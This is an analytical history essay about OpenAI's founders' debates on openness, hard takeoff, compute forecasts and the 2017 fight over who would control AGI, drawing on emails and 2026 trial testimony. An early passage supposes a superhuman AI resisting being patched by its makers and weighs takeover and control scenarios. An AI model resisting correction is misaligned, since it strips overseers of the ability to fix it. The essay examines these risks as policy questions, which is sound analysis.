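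His precedent was the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons and, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly did not press its advantage. This is a single case and not a close one, because the monopoly lasted four years and the bombs couldn't design better bombs or run an economy. His argument is weakest here, because a reader who fears permanent dictatorship nearly as much as extinction could reasonably take the founders' side.

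The case against open-sourcing AI is much stronger if takeoff is fast and control is hard. Alexander wrote that tens of millions of people have tested Google Maps, and it still occasionally directs somebody over a cliff. Google can patch Maps when that happens, but a machine more capable than its makers might resist being patched. Tests on an AI as intelligent as a cow might also reveal little about the same AI a month later, when it could be superhuman and have many more ways to cause trouble. Dr Good would need as much time as possible for testing, and publishing his work would leave him less. Secrecy wouldn't be enough by itself, because Dr Good would still have to be ahead and his tests would have to work.

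Alexander mostly assumed that a slow takeoff would solve the control problem, because people could keep adjusting their AIs until they behaved as intended. This may be too hopeful, since control could stay hard for twenty years while machines gradually improve. In that case, publishing the early systems would let thousands of outsiders look for faults while the faults were still harmless, but publishing later ones would be riskier, because nobody can recall a program that people have already copied. The sensible policy would then be to start open and become less so, which Sutskever proposed two weeks later for a different reason.

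The four combinations aren't equally likely. A fast takeoff leaves less time for testing, which makes control harder. Someone who expects a fast takeoff should therefore give most weight to the case that worried Alexander.

### What a six-month lead is worth

The formula for a leader's advantage is two raised to the power of the head start divided by the doubling time. It shows what the founders were trying to prevent and what they would have to give up to prevent it. The table shows the advantage of a developer who is six months ahead, and then of the same developer if publication cuts the lead to two weeks.

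| Capability doubles every | Advantage with a six-month lead | Advantage with a two-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.4 times | 1.03 times |
| Month | 64 times | 1.4 times |
| Week | 67 million times | 4 times |

Rivals can tolerate a six-month lead if capability doubles every year, but the same lead makes them irrelevant if it doubles every week. Openness does the most to equalise power when takeoff is fastest, so Alexander went too far when he wrote that OpenAI's strategy "stops being useful" in a hard takeoff. He had in mind a takeoff so quick that nobody really owns the AIs by the end, in which case it hardly matters who is ahead.

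A six-month lead gives the leader a large advantage, but it also gives a careful leader six months to test the system. Cutting the lead to two weeks would leave only two weeks for testing. Choosing the right lead requires deciding whether to fear the leader's intentions or the AI itself more.

The table assumes that everyone's capability doubles at the same rate, so the ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's stays the same however long the race lasts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a stronger claim when he testified for Musk in 2026, saying that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and an increasingly big lead, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). For the ratio to grow, the more capable system must also improve faster. In Solomonoff's example, where computing speed becomes infinite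 after four years, a developer six months ahead starts with 14 per cent more speed than a rival. The developer has twice the rival's speed after three years, and seven times the rival's speed five months later. Publishing ideas worth the same lead would do far more good, or far more harm, early in such a race than under steady growth.

### An hour on a Saturday morning

An email on 2 January 2016 brought the essay to Musk's attention. Copies released in 2024 hid the sender's name, but the version from the 2026 trial identifies him as Demis Hassabis. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the email and the replies.

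Hassabis remarked that Musk and others from OpenAI had been giving interviews praising open-sourcing AI, and said he presumed Musk realised this was not "some sort of panacea" for the safety problem. He thought there were many good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay for some of the more obvious arguments, mentioned other important considerations without naming them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

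The email is timed 8:12 a.m. in California, and Musk forwarded it to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman six minutes later. Sutskever answered at 9:06, and at 9:11 Musk replied only "Yup". The published thread includes nothing from Altman or Brockman, and no counter-arguments for Hassabis.

The email is better evidence of Hassabis's views on openness than of his views on takeoff. He endorsed "some" of the essay's points without saying which. Someone could agree that careless people shouldn't have powerful AI and still expect the takeoff to last ten years.

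Hassabis also had a company to defend. If openness was dangerous, then DeepMind's secrecy was the responsible policy, and OpenAI's interviews made that secrecy look bad. The Verge's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head* recounts that, a few months later, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to talk to him because they feared OpenAI would create a public narrative "that it's wrong to have any closed-source AI". But DeepMind could read whatever OpenAI published, so Hassabis's commercial interests don't obviously explain why he advised a competitor to stop sharing its research.

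Hassabis probably thought of himself as Dr Good, but Musk didn't see him that way. Brockman testified in 2026 that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil. A long lead for the careful developer is reassuring only to people who agree on who that developer is, so Musk and Hassabis could have agreed with all of Alexander's essay and still drawn opposite conclusions.

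### What Sutskever conceded

Sutskever replied that Alexander's essay was about "a hard takeoff scenario". He wrote that if AI did improve that suddenly, and if making it safe also made it more difficult to build, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI, which would then take off.

Up to this point, Sutskever was summarizing an argument that depended on two conditions, and he didn't say how likely he thought either was. He then gave his own view, without the conditions, that as AI came nearer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He needn't have expected a fast takeoff to hold this view, since a small chance of one would be enough for somebody who thought that withholding some research had little downside. The email therefore shows only that he took the possibility seriously enough to let it affect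 policy.

Another email from the same winter suggests that Sutskever didn't think AI was a single discovery away. On 19 February, Musk wrote that he was surprised how long AI researchers were taking to work out "concepts", which didn't sound very hard to him. Sutskever replied that solving concepts would not by itself produce AI, because other problems remained. That doesn't rule out a fast takeoff after the last problem is solved.

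Sutskever's summary also changed Alexander's argument a little: the person to fear was no longer the most careless in the world but an unscrupulous one with a lot of hardware. Adding hardware makes sense, because a method is of limited use to someone who can't afford to run it, and this narrows the suspects from everyone with an internet connection to a few companies and governments. "Unscrupulous" is less helpful, because the people to worry about are those who don't believe in the danger. An AI that nobody can control would threaten its builder too, so an unscrupulous person who understood the danger would have good reason not to build it.

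The point about hardware implies that if everyone has the same published methods, the group with the most computers wins. In 2016 that was likely to be Google, the company OpenAI had been founded to counterbalance. None of the founders mentioned this problem with OpenAI's original plan in the exchange.

Sutskever's solution was to be open now and less open later. This partly answers Alexander, because most research from early 2016 was a long way from anything dangerous. But the plan only works if somebody notices when it is time to be less open. If machines approach human level gradually and then take off quickly, OpenAI could see AGI coming and stop publishing in time. In Alexander's version, the jump begins at the intelligence of a cow, and the last paper that looks harmless might contain the principle somebody else needs. Earlier papers would also remain available. If an AGI needed a hundred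 ideas and OpenAI stopped after publishing ninety-five, Dr Amoral would have only five left to find.

The founders also did not agree on a date or a test. In the same February email, Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two to three years. On that view, OpenAI was already fairly close and should have been thinking about what to withhold. But its bylaws, which took effect two days after the January exchange, had no rule about dangerous releases.

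### The remark about recruitment

In the rest of the email, Sutskever wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI "after its built", but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Three weeks earlier, Altman had told the public that all of the group's work would be available to everyone.

He then added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Researchers build their reputations by publishing, so a laboratory that let them publish could attract people who might earn more elsewhere. This is the only reason for openness he gave in the email. He didn't mention the reasons Altman and Musk had given Levy, that open research would prevent a dictatorship and make AI safer.

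Sutskever's bracketed remark about recruitment is limited evidence on its own, since he wrote the email in under an hour on a holiday weekend. He was also answering an objection about danger and may have seen no need to repeat reasons that everyone on the thread already knew. But the remark fits the preparations for the launch, when Brockman wanted above all to appeal to researchers and Musk said the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. Recruitment was at least an important reason for openness, and the founders didn't mention it when they explained the policy to the public.

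Openness also becomes less useful for recruitment, regardless of takeoff, once a laboratory is famous and can pay well, because it no longer needs to publish in order to hire. OpenAI's founders thus had two reasons to expect to become less open, which were protecting the world and no longer needing openness to attract staff. If OpenAI later became less open, that alone wouldn't show which reason had led to the change.

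We can't tell from Musk's "Yup" which parts of the email he agreed with, or whether he had read the essay. But he didn't object to a plain statement that OpenAI would become less open and needn't share its science.

### The answer for Wired

Brockman had to explain the policy publicly in March, when a fact-checker from Wired sent him questions about an article on OpenAI. On 21 March he sent Musk his draft answers. He wrote that OpenAI believed the best approach in the short term was "giving away our research", but that in the longer term it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". In all cases, he wrote, OpenAI would give the benefits of its research to the world rather than to one institution. Musk replied six hours later, "Sounds good".

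Brockman suggested only that OpenAI might delay sharing something dangerous. This is close to what Sutskever had written in January, but Brockman mentioned neither a hard takeoff nor recruitment. His position was also milder, since Sutskever thought it fine not to share the science. A delay makes sense in a slow takeoff because it gives others time to prepare defences, but in a fast takeoff it could decide who wins.

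Brockman also improved on Altman's argument that many AIs would restrain a bad one. He wrote that this could work if there were many agents "with about the same capabilities", an assumption that might not hold in a fast takeoff, but he said he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. The draft is the most careful statement of the policy from OpenAI's first months. Two years later, the company similarly wrote in its Charter that it expected to publish less as safety concerns grew.

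Bostrom examined the question at length in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He treated openness as several separate policies, because a laboratory can be open about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals. He thought more openness was mostly good in the short term. In the long term, he still thought openness about safety techniques and goals was good, but openness about code and science might make the race closer as advanced AI approached. A laboratory might then be unable to win if it adopted any safety measure that caused a delay or made its system perform worse.

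This is Dr Good's problem again, but Bostrom's version doesn't need a takeoff of weeks. Two evenly matched companies can be afraid to stop for six months of tests even if AI takes ten years to get from human level to far beyond it. The January emails lacked Bostrom's distinctions. Sutskever wrote about sharing "the science" as if it were one thing, but a laboratory can keep a powerful model to itself and still publish everything it knows about controlling one.

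### The emails in court

When Musk first sued OpenAI in 2024, he complained that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). Within days, OpenAI published the January 2016 exchange and claimed that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". In the main text of its post, OpenAI quoted Sutskever's sentences about being less open and not sharing the science, followed by Musk's "Yup".

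The quotation left out the beginning of the email, about a hard takeoff, and the end, about recruitment. Omitting the recruitment passage spared OpenAI some embarrassment. Omitting the hard takeoff passage is odd, because it removed the safety argument for secrecy, the most respectable reason the company had. Without that argument, readers could easily think that Sutskever had simply been planning to keep the technology for OpenAI.

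OpenAI's claim is fair but limited. Musk answered "Yup" when told that OpenAI needn't share its science, so he couldn't easily maintain that he had been promised all of it. But he agreed to secrecy in a discussion of unsafe AI, when OpenAI was a charity. The email doesn't show that he would have accepted secrecy for profit, or an exclusive arrangement with Microsoft.

At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the Microsoft deal had broken "every commitment" OpenAI had made and that the company was no longer open source, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 30 April, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk about the "Yup" email, then asked whether Musk's company xAI had open-sourced its advanced versions of Grok. "No, but it will," Musk replied, as The Verge's *An “ongoing conversation” around open source* reported. Shown emails in which the founders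 discussed closing the technology or making money from it, Musk said that Altman and others had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot*. That answer shifted the subject from openness to ownership, but it was his better argument, because the January email contains nothing about giving up nonprofit status.

The lawyers had little reason to ask whether a hard takeoff was likely. AP reported that the judge had warned them that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

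Brockman's testimony suggests that OpenAI began withholding work to stay ahead of competitors, a reason Sutskever hadn't given in January 2016. One of the company's early projects was a program that played Dota 2, an online battle game. Such a program was not close to causing a hard takeoff. Lawler and Lopatto (2026) reported that, according to Brockman, DeepMind was working on something similar with a different game but "had nothing" yet, and this contributed to the decision not to open-source the technology.

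In her closing argument, Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, gave much the same reason for the company's later change of legal purpose. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, she said the company removed "open source" from its certificate to avoid accelerating its competitors' progress. Dr Good keeps his research from Dr Amoral for the same reason in Alexander's race, but so does any company with a trade secret. OpenAI could have distinguished itself from such a company by continuing to publish its safety methods while withholding the rest, or by using its lead to test for longer, but the January emails committed it to neither.

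## Sutskever's 2017 forecast of a sudden arrival through computing power

In February 2016, a few weeks after the exchange about a hard takeoff, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. He thought big computer clusters were worth having, but less important than the top people who produced the ideas. By the summer of 2017 he thought hardware largely determined which ideas people could find. In a 12 July email to Musk and Brockman titled "The business of building AGI", he argued that within a few years a laboratory might start an experiment in the evening and have AGI the next morning.

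A month earlier, Sutskever had described what changed his mind. A big cluster used to help a laboratory run more experiments, but it couldn't speed up a single large experiment, so a university could compete with Google. Researchers had recently learned to make hundreds of GPUs (graphics chips that do many calculations at once) work together on one experiment. Such an experiment could be 100 times bigger than one on a single machine and take about as long. He thought 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly.

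### Why a week of training matters

The July email, which OpenAI published in 2024 with a few parts blacked out, begins with the history of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Sutskever wrote that this early idea had been right and had needed only modern hardware. He claimed that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers can't keep everything in their heads during longer runs and use a bigger model when runs are shorter. He called this a fact about human psychology more than about AI. If he was right, hardware speed limits the size of the models people explore, and therefore what they can discover.

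His figure is roughly right. Data that OpenAI released in 2018 includes training times for nine well-known systems. Only two took between 7 and 10 days, but all nine took between 4 and 30, and the median was 10. OpenAI itself later trained its program for the game Dota 2 for ten months, far longer than his figure.

The next step in Sutskever's argument is weaker. He admitted that several key ideas were still missing, such as how to make a system curious, or able to use what it knows about one subject to learn another. But given enough hardware to test ideas in 7 to 10 days, he wrote, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". He compared this to physicists, who he thought would quickly work out the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator. Physicists did get a much bigger accelerator, which found the Higgs boson in 2012, but they still have no complete theory.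 The history he relied on also consists of problems that faster computers had helped to solve, so it is weak evidence about those still unsolved.

He then forecast that hardware for deep learning, the kind of AI that uses large neural networks, would get ten times faster every year for four to five years, for a total speedup of 10,000 to 100,000 times. Moore's law, under which chips improve about twofold every two years, would give a speedup of four to six times over the same period. He expected the gain to come from new chips built to do many calculations in parallel.

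### Waking up to AGI

Sutskever wrote in 2017 that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment could use so much computing power that "there's an actual chance of waking up to AGI, given the right algorithm". He expected researchers to need another two to four years of experiments to find that algorithm, probably by having AIs compete with one another in simulated worlds. His forecast therefore put the hardware at about 2021 and AGI at 2023 to 2025.

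Sutskever's sudden jump differs from the one Good and Bostrom described, in which a machine improves itself after reaching roughly human level. He described a laboratory jumping to human-level AI, with people doing the research. The closest he came to discussing self-improvement was a remark that Google had used a huge amount of computation to design an image classifier, which usually takes researchers a lot of time. He mentioned it to show what hardware could do.

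In the email, Sutskever therefore forecast how AGI would arrive but didn't discuss how fast it would improve afterwards. But an overnight arrival could easily lead to a fast takeoff, because the computers that trained the AGI could then run many copies of it. In 2018, OpenAI's program played 180 years of Dota 2 every day, or about 66,000 times real time, according to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). An AGI would be far bigger than a game-playing program, so the ratio might be very different, but one laboratory could plausibly gain thousands of artificial workers overnight while nobody else had any. Altman had hinted at this argument for a fast takeoff in his footnote about brain simulation.

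A sudden arrival requires spare computing power, so the hardware has to be ready before the algorithm. If someone found the algorithm first, early versions would run slowly on barely adequate machines, and everyone could watch them improve. By Sutskever's dates, the hardware would arrive two to four years before the algorithm.

However, his own rule about training times makes an overnight surprise less likely. If hardware gets ten times faster every year, a run that takes one night would have taken eight days about 15 months earlier, and he thought researchers preferred the eight-day run. They would probably check on it every morning. The result would surprise them only if hardware had advanced so far that a quick test of a new idea was enough to produce it. He also expected years of experiments on enormous machines before anyone found the right algorithm, and some of the near misses would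 presumably be impressive enough to warn people.

### "AI and compute"

Ten months after the email, OpenAI published measurements that seemed to support it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated how much computation had gone into training fifteen systems. They ran from AlexNet, the image classifier that Sutskever had helped to build in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs of 2017. The unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day. Where they could, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied:

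computation = number of chips × speed of each chip × days of training × share of capacity used

For AlexNet this gives 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or about 0.006 petaflop/s-days, and a direct count gave 0.0054. OpenAI aimed to be right to within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough here because the compute used in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. The post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records, and compared it with 18 months for Moore's law. OpenAI later changed the Moore's law figure to two years.

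Doubling every 3.4 months is slightly more than tenfold growth a year, which is close to Sutskever's figure. But he had predicted faster hardware, and Amodei and Hernandez found that growth had come mainly from researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Carey (2018) calculated what continuing this growth would cost in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so a dollar bought only about 20 to 80 per cent more each year. A laboratory therefore had to spend roughly six to eight times as much to increase its computation tenfold in a year. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, Carey calculated that the largest experiment would cost $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Google or Amazon, within 3.5 to 4.5 years. After five or six years it would cost $200 billion, or 1 per cent of the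 US economy. He thought much cheaper chips might prolong the trend, but expected it to last ten years at most.

Carey also gave estimates of how much computation AGI would need, which Sutskever's email lacks. One guess is the amount needed to simulate a human brain for the eighteen years it takes to grow up. Using a middling estimate of the brain's speed, that is about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would have reached in 3.5 years. That is close to Sutskever's four years, but the estimates Carey collected run from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, to 70 trillion. That range was too wide to tell whether four more years of growth would be enough.

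Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could just as easily be a reason to expect slower progress. If computation had grown much faster than people thought, each increase had produced less progress than they thought. Someone who assumed that computation doubled every 18 months would have attributed six years of advances to a twelvefold increase, or fewer than four doublings, when there had actually been about eighteen. Garfinkel accepted that more computation could still bring AGI closer if there was some threshold to cross, but he found it hard to make a convincing case for one.

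The trend soon slowed. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, which used about ten times as much data, put the doubling time closer to six months. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* later estimated growth of four to five times a year up to May 2024. By its figures, training OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020 took no more computation than training AlphaGo Zero did in October 2017. With tenfold yearly growth, it would have taken nearly 400 times as much. Growth of four to five times a year compounds to between 1,000 and 3,000 times over five years, far below Sutskever's 100,000.

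Epoch AI tentatively suggested that until about 2018 experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could grow them quickly by using more of it. After that they needed large dedicated clusters. If this is right, the spare computing power that Sutskever's scenario needs did exist, but researchers had used up much of it before anyone had an algorithm for AGI. More recently, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and that its computing power grew about fourfold each year. Better chips therefore increased its computing power by only about a third per year, and the rest of the growth came from adding data-centre capacity.

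### Grading the forecasts for 2020

Sutskever also made four forecasts for "the next three years", which ended in July 2020.

| Forecast | July 2020 | When it came true |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | Wrong | Not yet, in 2026 |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | Wrong for systems that learn | Around the start of 2026 |
| AIs consistently win programming contests | Wrong | 2025, at the earliest |
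| Convincing chatbots, but none that passes the Turing test | Partly right | Late 2022 |

Sutskever's robotics forecast was his least accurate. In June 2017 he promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese balls. In October 2019 OpenAI showed a hand that could solve the cube but often dropped it. OpenAI later closed its robotics team, and in 2026 robots still can't do most household jobs reliably.

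How the forecast about theorems fared depends on what counts as fulfilling it. A conventional theorem-proving program had already settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem from the 1930s, in 1996, so Sutskever presumably meant a system that learns. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described an AI solution to one of Paul Erdős's open problems as more or less autonomous. The problem was fairly obscure, but AI systems went on to harder ones later that year.

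A human narrowly beat OpenAI's system at a leading Japanese programming contest in July 2025. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its models had solved all twelve problems at the main world finals for university teams, one more than the best human team. One contest doesn't show that AI wins consistently, so 2025 is a generous date for that milestone.

Sutskever's best forecast was about chatbots. Some chatbots of early 2020 could hold a fairly natural conversation, but most people first met a convincing one when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He was right that none would pass the Turing test by 2020. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a character.

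The slower growth in computing power explains only part of the delay. Three years of tenfold annual growth multiplies computing power by 1,000, which would take between four and five years at the rate Epoch AI measured. That moves the deadline from July 2020 to late 2021 or the first half of 2022, close to ChatGPT's release but years before the results in programming and mathematics. Those results needed either more hardware than Sutskever thought or ideas that took longer to find.

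The same correction leaves time for his forecast of AGI to come true. Hardware 10,000 times as powerful would arrive in 2023 or early 2024 instead of 2021, and the algorithm between 2025 and 2028. But AI hasn't developed in the way he described. The leading models of the 2020s trained for weeks or months and learned mostly by predicting text, while competition between AIs played a much smaller part. Companies released one model after another, each somewhat better than the last, which looks much more like a slow approach to AGI than an overnight one.

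### Dota 2 and the timeline

OpenAI had some evidence of its own that hardware could replace ideas. On 23 April 2018, after talking to Altman, Zilis wrote to Musk that the program for five-a-side Dota 2 was doing better than expected, and that its sharp improvement was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

OpenAI's results in the video game Dota 2 were a reason to revise a forecast of AGI because they contradicted a belief about long-term planning. A game of Dota 2 involves long plans whose results appear much later. OpenAI wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed that such problems would need fundamentally new methods. Instead, an existing method worked when OpenAI ran it on enough computers. In June 2017, each experiment on the simpler one-against-one game had used more than 1,000 processor cores. A year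 later, the five-against-five program used 128,000 cores.

The program also needed far more practice than a person does. By 2019 it had played about 45,000 years of games, according to OpenAI, roughly 33,000 times the 12,000 hours that Brockman gave as a top professional's minimum. A laboratory can simulate that many games, but not the work of running a company or curing a disease. The result was good evidence that researchers had underestimated their methods, but weaker evidence that those methods would soon produce AGI.

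Zilis's note is also second-hand, and it concerns the timeline; she didn't mention anyone worrying that AGI would improve faster once it existed. Two months later, Brockman connected the two subjects in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, given to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. He expected large yearly increases in computing power for at least five more years, and said nobody knew whether this "incoming tsunami of compute" would be enough for AGI. He said the core danger of AGI was rapid change, which might leave people somewhere undesirable before they could see where they were going. A fast takeoff would be the extreme case, but he also meant faster economic growth, with people and machines working together.

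### What OpenAI would have to buy

If hardware determines who builds AGI, people who want AGI to be safe have a reason to own the hardware. Sutskever ended the July email with a list of what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI":

- the best AI results in the field every year
- 5,000 GPUs instead of 600 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year
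- 200 staff by January 2020, up from 55
- "an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up whose design he thought far ahead of the others

Sutskever thought that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, but that the total needed for AGI would be less than $10 billion. With that money, he wrote, OpenAI would have a real chance of setting "the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

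Safety appears in the heading of the list, but none of the four items is safety research. The last item is also hard to reconcile with the 2015 plan, in which sharing AI widely was supposed to stop anyone from getting too far ahead. Exclusive rights to the best chips would have given OpenAI the kind of lead it was founded to prevent Google from gaining. Such a lead could give it time for testing, as in Alexander's story of the careful developer, but Sutskever didn't say he would use it that way. The reasoning also depends on OpenAI being more careful than its competitors, and on those competitors not buying more computers in response.

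Musk and Brockman met the next day to discuss merging with Cerebras, and the conversation turned to whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit. The negotiations that followed broke down over who would control the new company, though no one involved disputed the need for money.

On 31 January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers and by then head of AI at Tesla, told Musk that computing power was probably necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient, because the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He argued that Google could copy any published advance almost at once and run it at a scale OpenAI couldn't afford. By continuing to publish without that scale, he said, OpenAI "might in fact be making things worse" and helping Google "for free".

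Sutskever had estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, had about 100,000 GPUs, 167 times as many as OpenAI. Sharing research does nothing to close a gap in hardware, but it also lets small laboratories copy large ones. In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. It took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, and a year later OpenAI used it to build the first of its GPT models. Karpathy's argument works best when the small laboratory has most of the good ideas, which OpenAI did not in this case.

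His preferred solution was for OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla, his employer, and fund itself from Tesla's car sales. He couldn't see any other way to raise money on Google's scale within a decade. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman a few hours later and called it "exactly right".

Brockman had already replied to an earlier message from Musk that night with a different plan. He wrote that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. Some of those people were interested in donating, but there was a "very large appetite" for investing. Over the next three years, OpenAI had to build its own AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team. Brockman still hoped OpenAI could remain a nonprofit, and he wanted to put more effort into safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." The forecast that had made hardware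 urgent was now also helping to raise the money for it. But investors would want a return, which OpenAI eventually offered through a new company with a cap on profits.

A belief that AGI needs enormous computers could also have supported a much cheaper policy of having governments track those computers. Very few organisations can build them, and they are hard to hide. Altman had proposed monitoring of this general kind in 2015. In his testimony, Brockman asked Congress to help measure AI progress and prepare for international coordination, but he didn't ask for any limit on how much computing power a laboratory could use.

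## The 2017 dispute over who would control AGI

In September 2017, during talks about turning OpenAI into a company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms might let him become a dictator through AGI. Musk had been making much the same complaint about Demis Hassabis since before OpenAI opened.

### Musk's fear of Hassabis

In February 2016, Brockman asked Musk how much to offer new researchers. Musk replied that he would pay whatever it took. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email that year, part of which Digitpatrox reproduces, he told Brockman and Sutskever that a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding had been "extremely alarming". He compared DeepMind to a team in the Super Bowl, the American football final, and OpenAI to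 one in the Puppy Bowl, a television programme in which puppies play on a toy pitch.

Musk didn't explain in either passage what Hassabis had said to alarm him. "One mind" may refer to DeepMind's technical aim of building a single general system, which the company could sell to everybody, as Google does with its search engine. That aim becomes a plan to rule the world only if the system gets far ahead of all others and its owner chooses to use it that way.

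Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times" and was "very consistent and fixated". The fear also affected how Musk thought OpenAI should be organised. According to The Verge, he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, in December 2016 that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been the wrong move, since people there felt less urgency. So he had a reason to want OpenAI to be a company several months before Sutskever argued that AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

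The fear continued after Musk left the board. In February 2018, Zilis texted him that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and that Musk underestimated his own ability to do it. Musk doubted that he could. That December, in an email quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he wrote that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". He attached a newspaper article about AlphaZero's success at chess and added that DeepMind was doing a lot more than this. AlphaZero's success was evidence of good research, but not of what DeepMind would do with power.

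Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had reported directly to Hassabis, called most of the emails' claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish". He said that he and his colleagues were just scientists trying to understand intelligence and do good things with it. He also accused Musk and OpenAI's leaders of abusing DeepMind's openness after it let them into its laboratories, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). De Freitas was well placed to describe the laboratory's mood, but he did not necessarily know what Hassabis would do if he had the only AGI.

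Hassabis isn't known to have answered the charge himself. His January 2016 email to Musk, published by Internal Tech Emails, was about open-sourcing AI, not who should rule. The reported terms of DeepMind's sale to Google are some evidence against Musk's view, since they would have kept Google from deciding alone what to do with AGI. But Hassabis reportedly had a seat on the board that would have decided instead.

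### Zilis's seven questions

On 21 July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and said the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied by proposing three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and finally a "Government project (when: ??)". The question marks suggest nobody had planned the last stage, but Brockman evidently didn't assume a private company would keep AGI for good.

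Three weeks later, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step, calling the win "the triggering event". That month, Zilis told Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, that Musk wanted control of the new company "to prevent this from going squirrely". Birchall asked Musk whether to keep withholding the usual quarterly donation of $5 million, and Musk said yes. Musk gave no reason in the exchange as The Verge describes it, but OpenAI depended heavily on his donations, so withholding one put pressure on the others whether or not he meant it to.

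Brockman and Sutskever discussed their worries with Zilis over the last weekend of August, and she sent Musk a list of seven unanswered questions. She marked one as non-negotiable, the question of how long anyone would have control. Brockman and Sutskever wanted "an ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI", with power over the company spread among several people after an initial two or three years. This had to hold whatever happened to them or Altman in the meantime. They also wondered whether, during the initial period, everyone else together could overrule Musk in an extreme case.

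They would accept Musk having near-total control at first if he worked five to ten hours a week, but if he worked less, they wanted him to have less control. Brockman still leaned towards equal shares for the founders, which Zilis thought was wrong. Both men wanted to raise much more than $100 million, because they expected the data centre alone to cost that much.

The two or three years fit Sutskever's July forecast surprisingly well, since he thought AGI was possible in about 2021 at the earliest. If Musk's control ended in 2019 or 2020, he would have run the company while it was working towards AGI but before it had it. The plan was sensible if the forecast was right. But if AGI came early, or if Musk found a way to extend his control, the agreement would not stop him from controlling AGI, which is presumably why they wanted it to be ironclad.

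Musk answered Zilis seven minutes after she sent the notes. He found them very annoying and asked her to encourage the two men to start their own company.

### Four seats out of sixteen

The talks went on anyway. Musk wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares, and Zilis reported that he sounded fairly firm about it. Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving him 51.20 per cent and the three other founders 11.01 per cent each, with shares set aside for employees. When they sent him a proposed division in September, he told them they were "pushing too hard".

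Musk's 51.20 per cent holding would have fallen to half if the company had sold new shares equal to only 2.4 per cent of the existing ones and he had bought none. But the founders had agreed that the directors, not the shareholders, would hold the power, so the number of board seats mattered more. Sutskever suggested three for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. Musk replied on 13 September that he should have the right to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that "this will change quickly", because the board would grow to twelve people, or probably sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

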